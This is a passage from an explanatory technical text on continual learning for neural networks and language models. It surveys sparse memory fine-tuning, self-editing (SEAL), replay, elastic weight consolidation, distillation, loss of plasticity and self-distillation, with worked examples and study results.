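The module's small size doesn't limit which answers it affects either. A rank-1 module measures how much of one pattern is present in $x$ and adds a fixed list of numbers scaled by that amount. If the pattern it learns from insurance claims also occurs in recipes, the model's answers about recipes change too. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a LoRA update applies to every token, so it can still interfere with everything the model does.

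### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Changing only the weights that store a particular lesson would avoid much of this interference, but in an ordinary LLM it's hard to tell which ones those are. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with a part designed for the purpose. In the middle of a network with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one block with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that the model learns in training. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the 32 slots whose keys match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. (It does this several times in parallel.)

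Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. Its score for slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1},$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch of text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (here 1,000), and $b(i)$ is how many of those use the slot at least once. This is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document.

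Suppose one slot receives 2% of the new batch's lookups but also appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/1001), which is zero. Another slot receives only 0.5% of the lookups but appears in just 9 ordinary batches, so it scores 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. Of the two, training changes only the second slot.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, in many paraphrases. They changed at most 500 slots per step, and some facts needed far fewer. Updating 25 slots was enough to teach the model that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. Sparse fine-tuning taught the model at least as many of the new facts as LoRA or full fine-tuning did. It also lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, by only 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning.

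The gap between 11% and 71% slightly overstates the sparse method's advantage over LoRA. Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) that suited it best, which was SGD for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two. In an appendix, they also report LoRA with SGD. Its score on the old questions then fell by only about 36%, if the starting score is estimated from runs that changed the weights too little to teach the model anything. But it learned less, scoring 0.58 out of 1 on the new facts, while the sparse method scored above 0.7. The sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW, so its advantage still looks real.

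The method requires a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. Goyal and colleagues added memory layers to a finished model with half a billion weights. They replaced three of its blocks with untrained memory layers and trained these on general conversations until the model worked again. It then learned new facts quickly and lost less of its mathematical ability than it did with full fine-tuning. They didn't compare the method with LoRA. Both teams tested how models learn facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that searching a database already handles facts well. They hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, but nobody has shown this yet.

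### Models that write their own training data

Training a model on a text doesn't ensure that the model can answer questions about it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short passages and tested it with questions about them, without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training and 33.5% after.

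Their method, SEAL, has the model rewrite each passage first, much as a student turns a lecture into notes. Given a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that construction began around 1924. These statements are a self-edit, and the model learns to write better ones by trial and error:

1. The model writes several self-edits for a passage.
2. For each one, the software trains a LoRA module on it and tests the result on questions about the passage.
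3. The software trains the model to produce more self-edits like the one that scored best.

Self-edits without step 3 raised accuracy to 39.7%. Two rounds of the full procedure raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with training material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL is slow and needs test questions for every passage. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, would take four to six hours if run one after another. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits in sequence, accuracy on earlier passages also gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. They used no safeguard against this, such as replay or a penalty on changing important weights.

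### Learning at several speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe that an ordinary LLM learns at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in the context to one another, adapts to every new token but keeps nothing when the context ends. Its stored knowledge doesn't change after training. They propose a chain of blocks that update at speeds in between.

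A system might have three blocks that update every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The fast block stores recent information and soon overwrites it. If that information was useful, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions of the design, the slower blocks also set the fast block's starting state, which can restore the overwritten information.

This gives reason to expect less forgetting but doesn't guarantee it. The follow-up paper *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) notes that catastrophic forgetting can still happen when the blocks' updates coincide, as all three would at the 10,000th token in this example.

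The Overhang essay describes an experiment in which models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in the context. An ordinary model largely forgot Manchu when it learned Kalamang, while a version with three speeds kept nearly all of its Manchu. The largest model that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch in this way had 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

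A system that changes its weights doesn't necessarily keep what it learns. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes Titans, a design by Behrouz and colleagues, as short-term memory because it updates some of its weights while reading but keeps the updates for only one episode. Behrouz and colleagues also say that what such methods learn is lost once the context is gone. A system of this kind learns continually only if the operator saves the changed weights for the next session.

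### Bounded, legible and individual updates

Updates also differ in three ways that affect how easily people can control them.

An update process is bounded if something limits how much change can build up. A notes file with a maximum length is bounded, and so is a LoRA module of fixed size that the developer retrains from the same base model each week. A chain of updates to all the weights, each starting from the last, is unbounded. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model, though SEAL restricts it to training data and settings. A limit on size doesn't limit harm, however, because even a short notes file can contain a harmful instruction such as "skip the tests when in a hurry".

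An update is legible if a person can read it and understand what the system has learned. Text is legible, weights are opaque, and sparse memory falls in between because an engineer can see which slots changed but not what they mean. Reading a text update shows what was stored, but the model may still ignore or misapply it.

An update can apply to one user or team, or be shared with everyone. Sharing lets the system learn from more evidence, but it can also spread mistakes and bad values to everyone and leak private information. Operators have more reason to share updates that change the model's weights. A server can process many people's requests together efficiently because they all use the same weights, and separate versions would lose much of that efficiency and need more storage. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full copies for 1,000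 teams would take 16 terabytes, while text files for those teams would fit on a phone.

### Do some skills need weight updates?

One reason to store what a system learns in its weights is that the context window is finite, and finding the right note among millions of tokens is hard. The Overhang essay adds that a model learning from its context probably recombines ideas it already has, while training could give it new ones. Much of a skill is also hard to look up. Lin and colleagues say it's unclear how searching a database would help with reasoning or coding, where an agent may not know what to search for.

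SEAL provides some evidence that training a model can work better than giving it examples in context. On a set of visual puzzles, a small model solved none when it only saw examples in its context, while 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer. But Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, chosen from those that the model could solve with suitable training, so the comparison favoured training.

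One argument for text memory is that ACE improved results on AppWorld by 17 percentage points with frozen weights. This shows that text can carry more than facts, although many of ACE's notes describe how particular apps work, which is closer to local knowledge than to a new way of thinking. Another is that text is easier to inspect and undo. Zhang and colleagues mention deleting a note because an expert finds it wrong or because privacy law requires it. Removing a single lesson from a model's weights is a research problem (a separate section covers editing single facts).

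For anything that fits in a few pages, text seems the better default. To justify training, an operator should at least compare the trained model with the original model given a note. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets up this test by training 20 facts into a model one after another and comparing the result with the original model given the fact in its prompt. The case for storing skills in weights is more plausible, but the evidence so far comes from small models and narrow tests.

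### Three lessons for a coding assistant

Suppose a software team wants its coding assistant to follow a naming rule, use a new library and debug more carefully.

The naming rule is that every function that changes the database must have a name starting with "write_". This rule belongs in the team's instruction file because it is one sentence long and can apply at any moment, so the assistant should have it in every session without searching. Other teams have other rules, so the update should apply only to this team. If the team changes its mind, someone can edit the line. An automatic check that rejects misnamed functions would enforce the rule more reliably.

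The library has 400 pages of documentation and a new version every few months. The team should put the documentation in a database, labelled by version, because it's too long for the instruction file and a model trained on it would keep using old commands after an upgrade. Search works well here because the library's function names appear in the code and make good search terms. The team can also add a line to the instruction file telling the assistant to consult the documentation before it uses the library.

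The debugging habit is the best candidate for training into the weights. The assistant tends to patch the first suspicious line it finds, and the team wants it to reproduce the fault with a failing test first, then narrow down the cause. This instruction fits in one sentence, but following it well requires judgement in very different situations. The team should still begin with a note, try the assistant on 50 old bugs with and without it, and train the model only if the note doesn't work.

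If it doesn't, the assistant's developer could train a LoRA module on successful debugging sessions from many projects. The module can be shared because most teams would want this habit, but its training data should leave out private code. LoRA is safer here than changing all the weights, since the developer can detach the module if the assistant gets worse at something else. Sparse memory might cause less forgetting, but so far it has been shown to work only with facts.

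## Updating a network without losing old skills or the ability to learn

To judge a method for updating weights, an operator has to measure what each update does to the skills the network already had. The usual record is a table in which $R(i,j)$ is the network's accuracy on task $j$ after it has trained on task $i$. For three tasks it might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
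| After training on task 1 | 90% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 78% | 85% | |
| After training on task 3 | 70% | 80% | 88% |

The diagonal (90, 85, 88) shows how well the network learned each task at the time, and the bottom row shows what it can still do at the end. Backward transfer is the average change from one to the other, over every task except the last:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,j)-R(j,j)\big)$$

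Task 1 has fallen by 20 points and task 2 by 5, so backward transfer is −12.5 points. It can also be positive if later training improves an earlier skill.

A network that learned task 1 and nothing after it would have a backward transfer of zero, which looks excellent, so researchers also report the average of the bottom row, here 79.3%. The empty cells can be filled by testing the network on each task before it trains on that task. These results show forward transfer, which Chen and colleagues describe as using knowledge from earlier tasks to help with new ones.

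### Knowing which task it is

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then horses from cows. In the task-incremental setting, the network is given the task label for each photo at test time. For a photo from the second task, it only has to choose between horse and cow, and random guessing is right half the time. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all four animals without the task label.

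That is harder than the odds suggest. No batch of training photos contained both a cat and a horse, so nothing taught the network to tell them apart. During the second task, every correct answer was "horse" or "cow", so training lowered the network's scores for "cat" and "dog" on every photo it saw, and it may well label every cat a cow afterwards.

In the domain-incremental setting, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, for example from photographs of cats and dogs to drawings of them. The network doesn't have to identify the task, but the same weights have to handle both kinds of input. The hospital model that starts to receive data from older patients is another example.

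### Replay

Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting:

1. After the network finishes a task, the software stores some of the examples.
2. During training on the next task, it mixes stored examples into the new batches.
3. Each training step lowers the error on the whole mixture.
4. The software adds examples of the new task to the store and, if the store is full, drops some old ones.

Mixing a small share of old examples into the new training data can preserve old skills. If some setting of the weights gets both tasks right, that setting has the lowest error on any mixture of the two, although training may take longer to reach it when the share of old examples is small. If the tasks conflict, the result depends on the proportions. In the one-weight network, where task A needed a weight of 1 and task B a weight of −1, training on B with 10% replay of A would settle at −0.8, and the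 network would forget most of A.

Replay also puts cats and horses in the same batch. *Pseudo Replay-based Class Continual Learning for Online New Category Anomaly Detection*, a 2023 paper on detecting faults in manufacturing, cites earlier comparisons in which replay did best when new classes arrived over time.

Which examples to keep is partly a matter of preference. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists methods that choose typical examples and others that choose examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Many methods choose at random.

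The costs are storage and, when the examples describe people, privacy. A typical failure is that the network memorises the few stored examples and loses the general skill behind them. Replay also protects only what somebody thought to store, and it can go on teaching last year's tax rules. (Whether the network's confidence still matches its accuracy after replay is a matter for a later section.)

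Some systems avoid storing old data by training a second, generative model to imitate it, as *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes. But the generator also has to learn one task after another, so it can forget too, and the network then trains on the generator's mistakes.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during new training. It tries to find out which weights the old task depends on, and makes those harder to move:

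1. After the old task, save every weight $\theta_i$ as $\theta_i^*$.
2. Run the old data through the network once more and measure how sensitive its answers are to each weight. This importance, $F_i$, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the answer as the weight changes.
3. Train on the new task with a penalty for moving important weights:

$$L = L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

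The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

For example, a network might have two weights that both equal 1 after the old task, the first with an importance of 10 and the second with an importance of 0.1. The new task's error is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-4)^2$, which is zero when the weights add up to 4. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and ends at (2, 2). EWC with $\lambda=1$ ends at about (1.02, 2.80), with nearly all the change in the less important weight. These weights add up to 3.82, so the network has learned the new task almost fully. By the penalty's estimate, ordinary training raises the old task's error by 5.05 and EWC raises it by 0.16.

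That estimate is reliable only near the old weights, and it treats each weight separately. If the old task depended only on the sum of two weights, the network could safely raise one and lower the other by the same amount, but EWC would penalise both changes. As tasks accumulate, more and more weights become hard to change. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) says that penalty methods in general may slow forgetting but also slow the learning of new concepts.

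EWC does not slow a finished model's answers, but it has to store an old value and an importance for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that takes another 32 gigabytes. And since the penalty contains no pictures, the network cannot learn from it to tell a cat from a horse.

### Distillation from the old model

Distillation tries to preserve the network's answers and lets the weights move as they like. Before training on horses and cows, the software makes a frozen copy of the cat-and-dog network. It then shows each new photo to both. The copy might rate a certain horse as 80% dog and 20% cat, which is wrong but informative, since it reflects what the copy has learned about muzzles and ears. The network being trained learns the label "horse" and, on its old cat-and-dog outputs, also learns to reproduce the 80 and the 20. Its loss is

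$$L_{\text{new}}-\alpha\sum_c p_{\text{old}}(c)\log p_{\text{new}}(c),$$

where $c$ runs over the old classes, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities from the copy and from the new network, and $\alpha$ sets how much the old answers count.

This method requires no old data, but it needs memory for a second network during training and time to run that network on every example. It fails when the new inputs have little to do with the old skill. If the household robot trains on pictures of dishwashers, copying its old reactions to them will do little to preserve its ability to tell which cups are fragile. Distillation also preserves the old model's mistakes along with its skills.

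### Separate parameters for each task

If each task has its own parameters, learning a new task can't overwrite an old one. A developer can freeze the original network, train a small module for each task, such as a LoRA module, and switch on the right module when the task comes up. SupSup, a method that Chen and colleagues describe, keeps the network fixed and finds a different subset of its connections for each task.

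Training a separate module for each task takes little compute and causes almost no forgetting, but storage grows with the number of tasks. If each module is 3% of the model's size, 33 tasks roughly double the total. Because the modules are isolated, a frozen module for task 1 also cannot benefit from anything the system learns in task 5.

The usual failure is choosing the wrong module. If each module is 95% accurate on its own task and 20% accurate on any other, and the software picks the right module nine times out of ten, overall accuracy is 87.5%, even though no module has become worse at its own task. So this approach works best in the task-incremental setting, where the correct module is given.

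### Retraining on all the data

The obvious alternative is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way to incorporate substantial new data. It needs no special method to prevent forgetting, and it works whether or not the network is given a task label.

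Retraining from scratch takes more computation each time because the data accumulates. If each month brings the same amount of data, retraining every month for two years means processing 300 months' worth. Training on each month's data only once would mean processing 24 months' worth, and adding a 2% sample of every earlier month at each update would raise that to about 29.5. According to Dohare and colleagues, retraining a large language model once costs millions of dollars.

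Retraining also requires the operator to have kept all the training data and to have the right to use it. Where data and computing are cheap, as they are for many small models, retraining still seems the sensible default, and more complex methods need evidence that they improve on it.

### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Retraining is often impractical in factories. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings to estimate when a machine will need servicing, and high-volume machines produce more readings than a company can easily keep. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this problem on real maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years.

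The setting is domain-incremental. New configurations enter production while older ones stay in use, so the model has to learn the new ones without getting worse at the rest. The study combined continual learning with robust optimization, a way of making decisions that hold up when the estimates behind them are somewhat wrong. It compared the result with several kinds of baseline:

- Fine-tuning, which trains the existing model on whatever is newest.
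- Domain-adaptation methods, which help a model carry over to data unlike its training data.
- Online learning methods, which update as readings arrive.
- A separate model for each configuration.

The continual learning methods predicted better than the baselines and led to lower maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40% lower. The comparison with separate models is interesting because separate models can't forget. Their likely weakness is that each starts with little data and learns nothing from the other 24.

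The study's cost measurements are useful because a missed breakdown and an unnecessary service each count as one error, though one may be far more expensive than the other. But costs depend on maintenance decisions as well as predictions, so the 40% figure does not measure forgetting. It also comes from one company, and a factory that can afford to keep all its data would still want a comparison with full retraining.

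In a separate Bosch project, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the missing data from the network itself, as they describe in a later version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Ordinary training tends to produce weights that depend heavily on particular training examples, and their method, ReCL, works backwards from those weights to reconstruct data from earlier tasks. It then mixes the reconstructions into new training, as replay would. They report large gains on public image collections and on Bosch's machining data, including a live stream.

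The 2024 version calls the reconstruction step an attack because the same technique can extract private data from a model. If a company deletes its records for legal reasons, some of them may therefore remain in the weights, and ReCL would reuse them.

### FOREVER

In experiments with language models, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, kept only 2% of the training data from each task, or about 20 of 1,000 examples.

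Their method borrows from studies of human memory. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so students do well to review after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. A model has no days, and the number of training steps is a poor substitute because some steps change the weights much more than others. FOREVER measures time by how far the weights have moved:

1. At each step, compute the size of the change in the trainable weights, $\Delta_t=\lVert\Theta_t-\Theta_{t-1}\rVert_2$.
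2. Add up the changes over the first 24 steps of a task. This total is one "day".
3. Replay old examples when the accumulated change reaches 1 day, 2 days, 4 days and so on.
4. During replay, also penalise the distance from the weights saved at the end of the previous task. The penalty gets stronger when the model is changing quickly.

If the steps become half as large after the first day, the second day lasts 48 steps, and the replay comes correspondingly later.

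The table gives results for a model with 0.6 billion weights on a sequence of 15 tasks, averaged over different task orders. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Backward transfer (points) | Average accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.0% | −17.5 | 52.3% |
| MoELoRA | 35.3% | −13.6 | 48.0% |
| EWC | 44.8% | −13.8 | 57.7% |
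| MixReplay | 65.1% | −11.4 | 75.7% |
| VBM | 68.1% | −6.1 | 73.8% |
| FOREVER | 69.4% | −5.0 | 74.1% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 77.8% | – | – |

Backward transfer can be misleading. MoELoRA, which spreads the learning over several LoRA modules, forgot less than plain fine-tuning but scored slightly lower at the end because it had learned less to begin with.

The largest gain in the table comes from using any replay. MixReplay, a simple version, finished 20 points above EWC. FOREVER scored about 4 points higher than MixReplay, but only 1.3 higher than VBM, an earlier method that also bases its schedule on human forgetting. FOREVER learned each task slightly less well than MixReplay but lost less than half as much afterwards, so the trade-off between stability and plasticity remains.

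Feng and colleagues also tested models of up to 13 billion weights. FOREVER's gains were modest but consistent. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a different set of 15 tasks, for example, it scored 50.6%, compared with 49.0% for VBM.

It is less clear whether these results would carry over to a deployed system. The experiments trained only LoRA weights, and the method restarts its clock and saves a snapshot at the start of each task, so it needs a signal that a new task has begun. A stream of user requests has no clear boundaries between tasks, so an operator would need a drift detector or an arbitrary timetable. Developers of language models can also reduce forgetting by adjusting the learning rate and by training on the model's own outputs, which the next section covers.

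### Loss of plasticity

These methods all aim to protect old skills. A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, even when it doesn't have to retain old ones. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Rich Sutton, published the most thorough demonstration of this in *Nature*.

The researchers needed a long series of equally difficult tasks, so that any decline in performance would be due to the network and not to harder tasks. They took 1,000 classes of object from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and trained the network to distinguish one pair of classes after another, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. There are about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones.

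Early in the series, networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a far simpler model that gains nothing from having many layers. The size of the training steps affected when the decline came but did not prevent it.

In this experiment the software reset the output layer whenever the task changed, which signals the change to the network. Dohare and colleagues call this standard practice but not ideal, and their other experiments avoid it. In one, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object from the CIFAR-100 collection, then 10, and so on up to 100. They kept all the old classes in the training data, so forgetting could not explain a bad result. At each stage they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes.

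At first the experienced network did better than the new one because its earlier training helped, which is a reason not to always retrain from scratch. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. The researchers compare this loss to giving up a notable advance such as batch normalization, which most image networks of this kind rely on.

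The decline was most dramatic in a simulated ant. A network learned to walk by controlling the ant's eight joints, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to align language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Its performance also declined when the friction stayed constant. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then deteriorated, and after 20 million it was failing every episode. An agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, so it can lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same.

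### Why networks stop learning

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the declining networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A common type of unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes a unit's weights so much that its total input is negative for every example, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the network's answers, so gradient descent leaves them as they are. As more units get stuck this way, the network has fewer usable units.

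The weights also kept growing. A training step that changes a weight by 0.1 matters a good deal if the weight is 1 but hardly at all if it is 100. The surviving units became more alike, so many of them did the same job.

These are plausible causes, but so far they have mainly been shown to accompany the decline. Other researchers blame the shape of the error surface, one of several rival explanations cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026). *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) argues from theory and experiments that deep networks made only of linear units do not lose plasticity, which suggests that the nonlinear units are part of the problem. But a linear network can't learn the complicated things people want deep networks for, and the paper concedes that little is known about what sustained plasticity requires.

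Some familiar techniques made things worse, including Adam, which is probably the most widely used optimizer, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. L2 regularization, a simple penalty on large weights, often helped. On the paired photographs, it kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It helped less on the ant with constant friction, because the weights became too small for the ant to commit to a good way of walking.

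This penalty is awkward to combine with EWC because it pulls the weights towards zero to keep the network able to learn, while EWC pulls them towards their old values to prevent forgetting.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes how each weight affects the error. A new network's random weights give its units varied starting points, and Dohare and colleagues think that training gradually uses up this variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a little more:

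1. Train as usual.
2. For each hidden unit, keep a running score of how much it contributes, $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights.
3. Every so often, take the unit with the lowest score and give it new random incoming weights.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers until it has learned something useful.
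5. Protect the new unit from replacement for a while, since its score starts at zero.

A unit with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.5 scores 1. A unit with an average output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.3 scores 0.03, so it would be replaced first. Replacements are rare: in the CIFAR-100 experiment, about one of the last layer's 512 units was replaced every 200 updates.

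This completely removed the decline on CIFAR-100. It also gave the best results on the paired photographs, and with a small L2 penalty it kept the ant walking and improving.

Continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting, though, and could make it worse. The running score mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. If recent training images showed only dishwashers, a unit that recognises porcelain would score low and might be among the first replaced. The experiments weren't designed to detect this, because the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes and nobody tested the photograph network on old pairs. A deployed system would probably also need replay to keep units for rare but important skills in use.

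### Do large pretrained models lose plasticity?

The Nature experiments used fairly small networks that started from random weights. Dohare and colleagues said a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. Their results leave the question open for the models most people now use, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Size seems to help. In a test on scrambled images of handwritten digits, the networks ranged from 100 to 10,000 units per layer. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some after only 150 tasks. A language model is far larger and starts from weights that already encode a great deal, but it is typically trained with Adam, and sometimes with PPO, both of which did badly in this study.

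The number of updates also matters. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so we can't learn much about it from FOREVER's 15. A company that updated its model weekly would need 38 years to reach 2,000 updates. One that updated every five hours, as Cursor has at times, would need about 14 months. This comparison is rough because an update is not the same as a new task. A developer who trains a fresh LoRA module from the same base model each time avoids the build-up of updates, but each module has to learn everything again.

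An operator can test for lost plasticity without knowing what causes it. Every few months, the operator can train the updated model and a copy of the original on the same new task, in the same way, and compare them on fresh examples. If the original learns the task better, the updates have probably reduced the model's plasticity. A test of old skills would not reveal this, because a model can keep all its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones.

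## Fine-tuning language models with little forgetting

Fine-tuning a language model on a new task often damages abilities it already had. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) reported that scores for general abilities, such as following instructions, fell by 33.2 points on average. Some researchers attribute such losses to training on text the model didn't write, while others think developers train too hard.

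### Learning from demonstrations or from one's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations. For a question $x$ with a demonstration $y^*$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the demonstration up to token $t$. This is essentially the next-token loss from pre-training, applied to the demonstration. Researchers call this off-policy training, because the text comes from someone else. (A model's policy is the way it chooses its outputs.)

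In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and software scores them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $A(x,y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ scored than the model's other answers to the same question. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. This is on-policy training, since the model learns from outputs it has just produced. It requires a reliable way to score answers, which many tasks lack.

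Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method that learns from demonstrations but stays on-policy. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and it works like this:

1. The model, as student, answers the question without seeing the demonstration.
2. A second copy, the teacher, gets the question and the demonstration. At each point in the student's answer, it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
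3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a moving average.

The loss adds up the distance between the two sets of probabilities along the student's answer $\hat y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

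Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it changes if they are swapped. The theory behind SDFT uses the opposite order, but this order worked better in practice.

The method relies on the model performing much better when it can see a demonstration. In one test, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights had to choose the right command for a software tool. It solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one.

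### Staying close to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why on-policy training might help. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. At the same level of success on the new task, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. They found the same pattern in a robot model that learned to pick up a can.

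The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over questions from the new task. An operator can measure this without data from old tasks.

Suppose a model has to name a long upholstered seat. It originally says "sofa" 45% of the time, "couch" 30% and "bench" 25%. RL rewards both correct words, "sofa" and "couch", so the probabilities might end up at 59.4%, 39.6% and 1%. SFT on demonstrations from someone who always writes "couch" might change the probabilities to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence from the original is 0.60 for RL and 2.16 for SFT.

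In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the distance the weights had moved explained at most 58%. With language models, the divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task should harm old skills, and they haven't tested the rule on the largest models.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, suggest one way supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could cause forgetting. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a score with one part for its meaning and another for its wording. SFT raises the scores of the teacher's preferred wordings on inputs from the new task. The same weights also process old inputs, where the wording part can now outweigh the meaning part and produce a wrong answer. They prove that, under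 certain conditions, SFT causes errors on a task the model had mastered, even though every demonstration is correct, while reinforcement learning (RL) causes none. The proof concerns a simple linear classifier, so we can't infer from it how much of a language model's forgetting happens this way.

*RL's Razor* also contains evidence that training doesn't have to be on-policy to limit forgetting. In the digit experiment, ordinary SFT caused less forgetting than RL when it used the set of correct labels calculated to be closest to the original model's own answers. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. On-policy training therefore seems to be a convenient way to stay close to the original model, but not the only one.

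Closeness to the original model's outputs may not fully explain forgetting either. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (May 2026) identified the attention heads, small components that relate tokens to one another, that a 3-billion-weight model used to answer chemistry questions. The model still used about 52% of those heads for this task after SFT, compared with 68% after RL. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's.

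This is evidence against using divergence as the only predictor, but it doesn't refute the rule in *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on old tasks instead of the new task. They also started RL from the SFT model, which had already moved away from the original. They traced the circuit with chemistry questions, so it may not be the circuit that supports the abilities they wanted to preserve.

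### How well on-policy methods work

In the SDFT study, a model trained with SDFT learned science question answering, tool use and medical reasoning in turn while keeping its earlier skills. With SFT, each skill declined once training on the next began. SDFT was also better than SFT at teaching facts about natural disasters in 2025. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the SDFT model scored 98% and the SFT model 80%.

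SDFT can also help when demonstrations leave out the reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues took a model that normally writes out long reasoning before answering and trained it on medical examples that gave only final answers. SFT shortened the model's reasoning and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%.

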